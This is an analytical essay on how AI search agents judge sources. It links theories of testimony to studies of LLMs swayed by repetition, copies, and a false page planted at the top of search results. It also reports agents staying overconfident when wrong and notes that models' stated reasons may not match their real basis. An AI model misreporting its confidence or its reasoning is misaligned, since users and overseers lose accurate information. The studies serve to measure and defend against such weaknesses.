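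The same agent could have both failings. It might open the first result when it recognises none of the names in a list, but choose a famous name when there is one, regardless of what the other pages contain. Either way, it could miss a good personal blog that has neither a high rank nor a famous name. In Song and colleagues' search for papers, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna gave eugeneyan.com, a machine-learning engineer's own site, scores of −37 and −30. Passing over a blog was reasonable there because the user had asked for papers, but the same habit would lead to a worse answer on a question that the engineer had answered better than anyone else.

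Telling an agent to prefer reputable publishers should keep it away from content farms, but it could also strengthen its preference for famous names. Anthropic's warnings about nameless sources, marketing language and cherry-picked data are more useful here because an agent can apply them to a page from any publisher.

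## What makes it reasonable to believe a source?

An agent that picks a paper because it carries a respected journal's name is treating that name as a reason to believe the paper. Most philosophers agree that people would know very little without relying on testimony. In the 18th century, David Hume called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life" (quoted in *Testimony*, Gelfert, 2018). But philosophers have argued for centuries about what a hearer needs before it is reasonable to rely on a report.

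The two main camps are reductionists and anti-reductionists. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady used these labels in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionists treat learning from testimony as a kind of inference and place a relatively heavy burden on the hearer.

### Reasons to trust a speaker

Reductionists usually trace their view to Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states it as two conditions. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and these reasons can't rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered defeater, meaning a reason to think the report is false. Suppose a friend tells Ann that he has bought a puppy. She hears him speak, remembers that people who told her such things were usually right, and infers that he has a puppy.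 Her trust in his word therefore reduces to perception, memory and inference.

Reductionists argue mainly from the danger of gullibility. If hearers didn't need positive reasons to believe a source, it would be reasonable for them to believe a random blogger they knew nothing against, which most people would call careless.

Global reductionists require a reason to think that testimony in general is reliable, but Coady objected that nobody could get one. A hearer who checks Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, will either go round in a circle or never finish. And nobody has time to personally confirm a fair sample of what others report about history, medicine and biology. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability. For example, people are very good at reporting what music they like but often much worse on politics.

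Fricker's own version is local, meaning that the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Ann could get such reasons by visiting her friend and seeing the dog. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker argues against the thesis that a hearer may assume "without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy" unless special circumstances count against it.

Her opponents reply that even the local version is too strict. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to confirm that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from them. A traveler who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger, but it seems reasonable to follow the directions.

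Reductionists have answers to both cases. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) suggests that children may have more evidence than critics suppose, because early on they can usually see what a speaker is talking about and that the speaker sees it too. The philosopher Tim Kenyon argues that the traveler can use evidence from the situation even without knowing the stranger. For example, giving directions is an ordinary exchange, and few people would gain anything by lying about where a hotel is. This answer works less well for a search result, because many people gain something when a reader believes their web page.

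### Trust by default

Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a report unless there is a reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. People reasonably trust their senses without first proving them reliable, and Reid believed they had the same kind of reason to trust one another's word.

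Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He called this the Acceptance Principle, and he didn't base it on experience of how often people are right. Coady argued that words could hardly have acquired shared meanings if most of what people said with them were false, so the existence of a common language suggests that most testimony is true. This is a good argument about everyday talk, but it supports much less trust in any particular website, because English would survive even if every article on antibiotics were wrong.

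Critics argue that trusting sources by default is gullible. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The person who finds it has no reason to believe or doubt it, because she doesn't know whether aliens tell the truth or even whether they use these words as she does. Believing the notebook seems irrational, but a rule of trusting by default appears to allow it.

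Some anti-reductionists respond by making the rule stricter. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson require the hearer to stay alert for signs of error. What the hearer learns about the speaker can also override the default. Goldman imagines a man in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The man may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

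Goldman also points out that default trust doesn't help when two sources contradict each other. A hearer may start out entitled to believe each, but she can't reasonably believe both. The woman asking about amoxicillin and her pill is nearly in this position with the FDA's label and the CDC's table, so she needs some further reason to choose between them.

### What the speaker contributes

Lackey requires something of both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs enough independent reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, which is less than Fricker asks for. The speaker must actually be reliable. These conditions would let the traveler learn from an honest local but would rule out the aliens' notebook.

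Suppose two strangers seem equally trustworthy to a driver. Rebecca, who is reliable, says that one highway is jammed, and Umar, who isn't, says that another is clear. If justification depends on a speaker's actual reliability, the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, despite being equally careful with both. Critics of related theories find this hard to accept, and the same objection seems to apply to Lackey's theory.

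The example suggests that whether an AI agent handled its evidence well should be judged separately from whether it ended up with a good source. If an agent reads two equally plausible sites and happens to believe the bad one, it was unlucky, and its developers would learn little by blaming its reasoning. They might do better to change which sites its search engine returns.

Defenders of the assurance view, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think this discussion neglects what it is to tell someone something. A person who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open invites the friend to trust her and guarantees that what she says is true. On Hinchman's account, the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason for belief, and the hearer gains that reason by recognizing her intention. Defenders of the view conclude that an assurance isn't a kind of evidence, because it has to be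 deliberate, whereas a fingerprint in the shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not the person meant to leave it.

Lackey objects to the assurance view with the case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn. She overhears the friend's remark and knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer does. The speaker has not assured Evelyn of anything, yet her belief seems no less well founded than the hearer's. The view also requires both parties to understand fairly complicated intentions, which would exclude young children.

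The eavesdropper objection seems strong when the question is whether the report is true. But an assurance does make some difference afterward, because the friend can complain if the shop turns out to be closed and Evelyn can't. AI agents are usually in Evelyn's position. Suppose an agent reads a nurse's forum reply to a patient. The nurse vouched for her advice to that patient, who may have described her other medicines earlier in the thread. An agent that quotes only the reply may give another user advice that the nurse wouldn't have given that user.

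### Vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) approaches trust through psychology and social science as well as philosophy. It argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. The main danger is that other people's interests differ from ours, so they sometimes gain by deceiving us. Honest mistakes are a smaller risk, since other people are wrong about as often as we are.

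Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together but still casually monitor everyone's path and pay closer attention when someone seems drunk or aggressive. "We could not be mutually trustful unless we were mutually vigilant," they write. They also question the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when something seems wrong, because a person who wasn't already vigilant would have trouble noticing that anything was wrong.

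People can be vigilant about the source or the content. A good source must be competent, meaning it has real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information with this audience. Both can vary with the subject and the situation. An art dealer may give excellent advice about Japanese prints, except when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. In one experiment, people rated the trustworthiness of faces, and ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings by people who had unlimited time. This shows that the impressions form quickly, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Agents that favor a shop because of its web address may be taking a similar shortcut.

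A hearer checks content by comparing a claim with what she already believes. If the two conflict, the right response depends on her confidence in each. She can dismiss a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner. If she guesses that a man is in his early twenties and he tells her he is 29, she should correct her guess. The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, because she has to give up some confidence in one or the other. Sperber and colleagues think people notice such conflicts with fairly little effort, because understanding a remark already brings the relevant background beliefs to mind.

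Researchers disagree about how well vigilance works. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) draws on psychological research to argue that monitoring speakers for signs of dishonesty is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. He concludes that Fricker is right that hearers need independent reasons to trust a speaker, but wrong that they can easily get them. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that even trained people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behavior. But they cite evidence that even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, which suggests that people judge sources by more than their manner.

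In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to another of Michaelian's papers, Sperber (2013) argues that vigilance can work even if hearers seldom catch a lie, because speakers who expect hearers to check have less reason to lie. Testimony would then be reliable partly because hearers are vigilant, and a hearer who stopped checking would be relying on the vigilance of others.

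If AI agents check claims less carefully than people do, anyone who writes for them has less reason to be accurate. Developers who learn that agents choose a tool more often when its description includes the word "world-class" will presumably add the word, whatever the quality of the tool.

### Depending on experts

Expert testimony is especially hard to check because the hearer often can't understand the reasons for it. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that everyone has to depend on experts, since no one has the time or ability to master every field. He called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind but allowed that it can still give the layperson knowledge.

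Goldman thinks this reliance needn't be completely blind. A patient who can't follow her doctor's reasons for a diagnosis can still have reasons to think the doctor has good ones. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions, so someone can have a reputation as an expert without being one. He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two supposed experts who disagree, and examines five kinds of evidence.

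A novice who can't judge whether two experts' premises are true may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have without knowing more. The warning applies even more to web pages, since a language model can write a polished defense of any claim.

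A novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, and how people who can judge expertise rate the two rivals. Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation as such ratings. They show that established members of a field found someone competent. If a whole field shares a bias, though, its credentials and consensus will reflect it.

Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well, but the gap is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid. Often there is no such clue. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should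 do when she has no good reason either to trust or to distrust an expert's sincerity, which he suspects is the usual situation.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can judge them without already knowing the right answers, because many claims become easy to check later. Most people can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. People can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked. A novice who has confirmed in this way that a few experts are reliable can extend some trust to the people those experts have trained or recommended.

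This evidence helps only a little with the amoxicillin question. The CDC has the stronger argument because it cites studies, but both agencies have excellent credentials, and the pharmacists who side with the warning may have learned it from the same source. A woman who takes both medicines and doesn't become pregnant learns almost nothing about track records, because she probably wouldn't have become pregnant anyway.

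Some philosophers hold that an authority's word should replace the hearer's other reasons, not add to them. Linda Zagzebski calls this preemption. Lackey objects that preemption would make it reasonable to believe an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. An agent that followed the rule would also have trouble with the amoxicillin question, because it would have to ignore the studies behind the CDC's table if it read the FDA's label first, or the label if it read the table first.

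An agent has often learned much of a subject in training, so it isn't quite the novice Goldman has in mind. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the disputed issue oneself and assessing the people who disagree, and calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice. An agent can attempt both, but if it judges sources by whether they agree with its memory, it will tend to trust the ones that repeat its mistakes. This is a real risk because agents often seem to search for confirmation of an answer they have already guessed.

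### Why five copies count as one

How much a source should change a hearer's mind depends on how much likelier the source is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says

new odds = old odds × P(source asserts the claim | true) / P(source asserts the claim | false)

Suppose an agent initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. It then finds a source that asserts the claim, and that source is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second source that is equally reliable and reached the same view independently multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

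If the second source only copies the first, it would make the claim whether or not it was true. Goldman shows that what matters is how likely the second source is to agree given that the first has already spoken:

P(second agrees | first asserts it, true) / P(second agrees | first asserts it, false)

A source that copies everything another source publishes repeats a claim with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so its agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The same holds for a site that republishes 40% of another site's articles without checking them. It has a 40% chance of repeating an article whether the article is true or false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1.

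A second source that checks a claim before repeating it adds some evidence. If it passes on 90% of the first source's true claims and 60% of its false ones, the ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds that a repeated claim is true from 4:1 to 6:1. The table shows some combinations, all starting from even odds.

| What the agent finds | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 to 1 | 80% |
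| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five independent sources | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Five copies of one report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source and one that partly checks it | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Five copies for, two independent sources against | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the last row, an agent that counted pages would see five against two and accept a claim that is probably false.

The starting odds also matter, and the agent sets them by checking the claim against everything else it knows. If the claim fits so badly that it has only a 10% chance of being true, one source of this quality raises that to about 31%. The agent should then look for better evidence, even though it has no complaint about the source.

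John Pollock suggested to Goldman that hearers could assume experts are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often learn from the same teachers and colleagues. The assumption is even less safe on the web.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about copies isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copy could carry some information if, for example, an editor reprints only from agencies that have served her well. Her choice is then a sign that the original is reliable, and a reader who knew nothing about that agency should take it into account. The calculation above leaves this out because it assumes the reader already knows how reliable the first source is. Most sites that copy health advice probably don't choose that carefully, so treating copies as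 a single source is still the better rule for an agent.

To apply the rule, an agent has to know where each page got its information. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could make this harder by producing material that seems to come from several independent sources. They propose cryptographically signed records of who created a piece of content and with what technology. They acknowledge that such records don't show that the content is true. An accurate record could still help an agent recognize that five pages have one author.

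### Is a database a witness or an instrument?

Theories of testimony deal with people telling each other things. A thermometer doesn't testify. It can't lie, and a person who relies on it only needs to know that it works and how to read it. A database seems to be somewhere between a thermometer and a person who testifies.

An agent can test a source by asking who made the claim. If it retrieves a warning on the amoxicillin label from a database, the claim comes from the people who wrote the warning, and the database only delivers it. *Real and Fake Testimony* (Fricker, 2023) treats face-to-face telling as the basic case of testimony and counts newspapers, broadcasts and anonymous internet sources as extended testimony, because they still come from people. The label would also be extended testimony, so an agent should ask whether the people who wrote it were competent and honest.

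A count of virus sequences, such as 266 matches for a query, is closer to an instrument reading than to testimony, because a program computed it and no person asserted it. But the program used dates and places that laboratories had entered, and those entries are testimony. The count can therefore be wrong because the download stopped early or because a laboratory recorded "Asia" and left out the country. Rerunning the query could fix the incomplete download, but the country would still be missing.

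AI-written text is harder to classify. Fricker calls it fake testimony. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw a similar conclusion from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that anyone who asserts a claim takes on a responsibility to defend it. They use his example of a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child doesn't grasp what follows from the words and so can't really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine can't assert or testify because nobody can hold it responsible for anything. They think its outputs justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

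One can accept the first part of this argument and doubt the last. A thermometer that has matched a hundred others seems to give some reason to believe its reading, even if nobody vouches for it. Lackey gives a similar example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately from the textbook. Her pupils seem to learn that humans evolved, even though she doesn't believe it herself. If so, knowledge doesn't always require a sincere speaker, and an accurate machine might also provide it. However, the people who wrote the textbook believed what it says, and an AI-generated article may have no such author.

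*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, recommends modeling AI systems as testifiers without settling the dispute over whether they really are, much as scientists study one thing by analogy with another. People could then ask about an AI adviser's track record as they would about a doctor's. They should drop the analogy where it doesn't fit, such as when asking whether the adviser is sincere.

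### Can an agent be a hearer?

So far we have treated the agent as the hearer, but on some accounts it can't be one. Brandom holds that judging, like asserting, means taking responsibility for a claim. If he is right and a machine can't take responsibility, it seems to follow that an agent can't believe what it reads. The assurance view also excludes agents unless they can recognize a speaker's intentions.

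Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, note that scholars still disagree about whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They set the question aside and define an epistemic AI agent by its behavior, as one that pursues goals related to knowledge without continuous human input and changes what information is available to others. They argue that the effects of such agents on people and other agents are what matter for ethics and safety. Their position is close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

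This seems the right approach for choosing sources. If an agent accepts a false warning and passes it on, the woman gets bad advice whether or not the agent believed anything. She is plainly a hearer herself. The philosophical question matters more for deciding who should answer for the mistake. Sparrow and Flenady have a point there, because the agent can't answer for it.

Marchal and colleagues propose that people should trust an agent only if it has three properties. It must be competent, which includes judging how reliable evidence is and telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. Its conclusions must be open to refutation, so it should be able to report how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its answer. And it must behave in ways that people would call honest and humble, such as admitting what it doesn't know and correcting itself.

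The paper tests none of these proposals, and it is rather skeptical of current systems. Agents pursue accuracy mostly because training rewards it, and the reasons they give may be plausible stories rather than the real basis of their answers. This makes the demand for openness hard to meet. An agent could report that it preferred the CDC because of its references when it actually relied on the name. Longer explanations don't necessarily help, since users may ignore them or trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation.

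### An unknown website

Suppose the agent finds an unsigned article on a health site it has never encountered. According to the article, amoxicillin doesn't affect the pill.

A strict reductionist would say the agent shouldn't rely on the article unless it has independent reasons to trust the site. It could get these by checking whether the cited studies exist and support the claim, and whether the site is right about things the agent can test. But nearly everything an agent knows comes from text that people wrote, both in training and in its searches. If its reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony, it has little left except its own calculations and some instrument readings. A workable version of reductionism would have to let the agent use sources that have already proved reliable.

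An anti-reductionist would let the agent believe the article until it found a reason for doubt. It would easily find one here, since the FDA's label carries a contrary warning and the agent presumably knows that many health sites exist mainly to attract clicks. It could then no longer believe the article by default, and would need the same kinds of evidence that a reductionist asks for.

On Lackey's view, the agent would need modest grounds for relying on the site, such as a plausible claim and real references, and the site would have to actually be reliable. The agent can't guarantee that the site is reliable, but developers can improve its chances of finding reliable sites by choosing a good search engine or restricting it to sites they have examined.

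On the assurance view, the agent would look for someone who takes responsibility for the article. A named pharmacist who answers readers' questions offers more assurance than an anonymous page, and an article that a program generated and nobody reviewed offers none. If the woman knows who vouches for a claim, she also knows whom to hold to account, though the claim may still be false.

Sperber and colleagues' account would have the agent check both the site and the claim, and check harder when more is at stake. The agent would check who runs the site, what they sell, and whether the claim fits the CDC's table and the studies. Here the claim fits them quite well, so the agent could give the woman the same answer but cite the CDC instead of the unsigned article.

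The views differ most when nothing contradicts a site and little depends on whether it is right. If the only page about a village museum gives its opening hours, an anti-reductionist would let the agent simply report them, but a strict reductionist wouldn't. A vigilant agent would also report them, and would add the museum's phone number so the user could check.

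## Whom do agents believe when sources disagree?

The unsigned article about amoxicillin was fairly easy to handle because its claim agreed with the CDC's. Often an agent's sources contradict each other, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The term also covers a text that contradicts what the model learned in training. To measure how much the source matters, researchers have to make the competing claims equally plausible.

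### A registry against a stranger

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented facts, so no model could have learned the answers in training. They described 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities in tables, then changed one detail at a time to another plausible value, which gave 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail. In one pair, Sarah Kim, a small business owner, was born in October 1986 according to one table and August 1987 according to the other. With no sources given, the models picked the changed detail about half the time.

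The researchers invented the sources too, so that the models couldn't rely on the reputation of real ones. The sources were government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers, social media users (such as @GrantedMortal7505) and people with ordinary names. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

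Each model had to choose between two answers, A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each letter, first without sources and then with them:

source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither table names a source. If the probability rises to 75% when that table is attributed to the registry and the other to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for the date itself. Many models also favored a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

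All 13 models favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available". They generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users.

All the models also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers labeled the same figures as article ID numbers, so large numbers alone didn't cause it. Khan and colleagues found less agreement among models when they replaced sources' names with follower counts, because some models preferred sources with fewer followers. In Schuster and colleagues' test, a person's age and gender had only weak effects, with most models slightly favoring women and older people.

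Ranking government sources first makes sense for a birth date, because a civil registry keeps the record. It would make less sense for Sarah Kim's eye color if the individual source were her sister. Circulation is even weaker evidence, because it measures popularity, and a widely read newspaper can be wrong about a small business owner's age.

### Stated preferences and the option to decline

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as the one shown by its choices, but stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with real publishers.

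In another test, the models could answer "Can't be answered", which was the right response when neither table had a source, because nothing favored either value. Only one of the 13 models gave that answer a probability above 50%, and seven gave it less than 3%. If a user asked one of those seven for Sarah Kim's birthday, it would almost certainly give a date without mentioning that the evidence was evenly split.

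### Two witnesses, or one who repeats himself

Schuster and colleagues separated the effect of a majority, where several sources agree, from that of repetition, where one source makes the same claim several times. They set a government agency against social media users in three versions and measured how much each changed the models' preference, compared with one user against the agency.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
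|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when they saw two copies of the table, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users shared a single copy, the models kept the government's answer. The switch therefore depended largely on repetition of the text and hardly at all on the number of users sharing it.

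This is nearly the opposite of how agents should weigh evidence. Suppose the registry is nine times as likely to publish the right date as the wrong one, and each user is twice as likely to give the right date as the wrong one. If one user disagrees with the registry, the odds favor the registry 9 to 2, or about 82%. A second user who independently found the same date as the first would lower the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and it would take four independent users to outweigh the registry. If the first user just posts the table again, the odds should stay at 9 to 2, as with the copied reports in the earlier calculation.

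A majority is evidence only to the extent that its members reached their conclusions independently. The two users' tables in the experiment were identical, so one user may well have copied the other. Even the switch in the first row of the table was therefore hard to justify.

People have a related weakness, the illusory truth effect: they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to be influenced by repetition alone. The instruction helped, but it restored the original ranking of sources only in the largest Llama model. Further training of a small model worked better.

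### Reprints in the news

Copying is common on the web. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most were syndicated, for example by news agencies or between newspapers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out the matching copies of many articles and the software missed rewritten ones.

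The researchers then gave four models reports from invented outlets supporting 80 false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true. The models almost never accepted a claim without a report, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they had little besides the reports to judge by.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
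|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models were much more likely to accept a claim after seeing three reprints of one report. Unlike the models in Schuster and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 was swayed only by reprints from different outlets, not by repetition from a single one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so reprints could hardly raise its acceptance rate.

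Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It accepted claims backed by three copies from different outlets only slightly more often than claims from a single report, a difference that could be due to chance, and it was the only model that consistently followed the note. But it arguably overreacted to the note, accepting none of the claims that came with it. Three copies of a story are as strong as evidence as the story alone, and the model had accepted 64% of claims from a single report. It also accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A language model can easily reword a story, so different wording is weak evidence that three reporters did their own work.

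### One false page at the top of the results

In these experiments, the models could judge only what the researchers gave them. An agent with a search tool can look for more evidence when its sources disagree. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They built four small artificial webs of about 20 sites each, including news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites, and deliberately made 43% of the sites unreliable. A language model wrote thousands of dated, interlinked articles for the sites.

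They wrote 587 questions about this material, removing any that a strong model could answer without tools. Agents could open any article and run searches that returned titles, snippets and site names, with effectively no limit on the number of calls. Each agent tried every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one change, a false article added at the top of the first search's results. This article contradicted the true answer with invented but plausible details, while all the true articles remained available.

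| Model | Normal search | False page on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly, with or without the false page. The questions were answerable, since people who tried a small sample from one of the webs got 98% right without the false page and 93% with it.

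The agents barely searched harder when they were shown the false page. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with it and 6.45 without it. An agent that noticed a contradiction and tried to resolve it would presumably have made several more. But extra calls weren't always enough. In one case GPT-5 made 162 calls to work out the order of some regulatory events and still got it wrong.

The agents also stayed confident when asked to rate how sure they were of each answer, from 0 to 100%. For GPT-5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 30 points to 64. Since it was right only 18% of the time, this suggests it was still around 80% sure on average. A user who relied on the stated confidence would have had little warning that an answer might be wrong.

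Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents treat a high rank as a sign of good evidence. This is plausible, but the false page always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its rank from that of its content. The agents also had only a basic prompt, with no advice about checking sources. Products with better instructions might do better.

### A shortcut among the records

*DRNoise*, a July 2026 test of newer models, helps separate the effect of a document's search rank from the effect of its content. It has 100 tasks whose answers an agent must piece together from records. For example, one task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, but it follows from certificate dates and shipping records, and also from a second set of records. The researchers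 then added one document, a short review in a trade publication, that plainly named a different supplier. They didn't fix its place in the search results.

| Model | Records only | With one false document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

These drops are larger than GPT-5's on the synthetic web, so a false page can mislead an agent without being guaranteed first place. GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found at least one of the true records in all 100 tasks, but it found a complete set in only 16, compared with 45 without the false document. It seems to have stopped looking once it had something that resembled an answer.

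Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. When they gave the model all the records and the false document at once, instead of having it search, its accuracy was 91%. GPT-5.4 could therefore usually reject the false document when it had all the records, but it seldom collected enough of them when it had to search.

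The researchers also varied the source of the false claim. GPT-5.4 had solved 81 tasks with records alone. It switched to the false answer in 84% of them when the claim came from a trade review, 83% when it came from an official audit report and 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. Believing the audit report is partly defensible, since auditors are supposed to have checked such records and most audit reports are not fabricated. Believing an anonymous poster over shipping records that the agent could have looked up is much harder to defend.

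Even true pages can mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true pages that answered a slightly different question from the user's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, though the drop varied widely between models. On one set of questions, Tongyi Deep Research's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. In 100 runs where the added pages appeared among the search results, it opened at least one of them in 74, whereas Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2. Some agents evidently avoid bad evidence by being more selective about which pages they open.

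### Why the experiments seem to conflict

Models ranked social media users last in Schuster and colleagues' test, yet GPT-5.4 often followed an anonymous forum post in a different setting. The difference in settings could explain this. Schuster and colleagues showed models two equally direct claims side by side, differing only in source, and the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In a live search, the agent first has to find the competing claim, and in *DRNoise* it also has to work that claim out from several documents. An agent that ranks forums low may still follow a forum post if it stops searching before it finds a better source.

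Schuster and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while the search experiments mostly used larger commercial models. The order of sources may therefore not hold for a current commercial agent. All the false pages in both search experiments were designed to mislead, so the drops in accuracy show what can happen when such a page turns up but don't measure how often one does.

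### Experts, friends and other AIs

Agents increasingly get information from other AI systems as well as from people. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and ethics. In each prompt, they also told the model that a group of one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time.

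The models followed experts far more than they followed friends or language models. When nine informants gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time if the informants were experts and 16.0% if they were language models. On ethics questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

Bajaj and Tiganj then gave models conflicting answers from one person and one other language model. The models rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. If the person was a friend, they sided with the friend in only 28% to 40% of cases and otherwise with the other AI. The models preferred expertise, and being human made little difference by itself.

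These results don't show that the models trusted experts too much. The models could not have detected that the advice was random, and nine real experts who had independently reached the same answer would usually be right. The results on the reading questions are more worrying. Those prompts included the relevant passage, so a model that followed wrong experts was ignoring evidence it had been given.

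Agreement among AI systems deserves less weight than agreement among independent sources because the systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine together were worth only about two independent votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models are more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer if they already found it plausible. When an agent asks a similar model for a second opinion, that model may therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

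Findings about whether models trust human experts or algorithms more can also go out of date quickly. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first ran the experiments for *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* in mid-2024. They asked eight models to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

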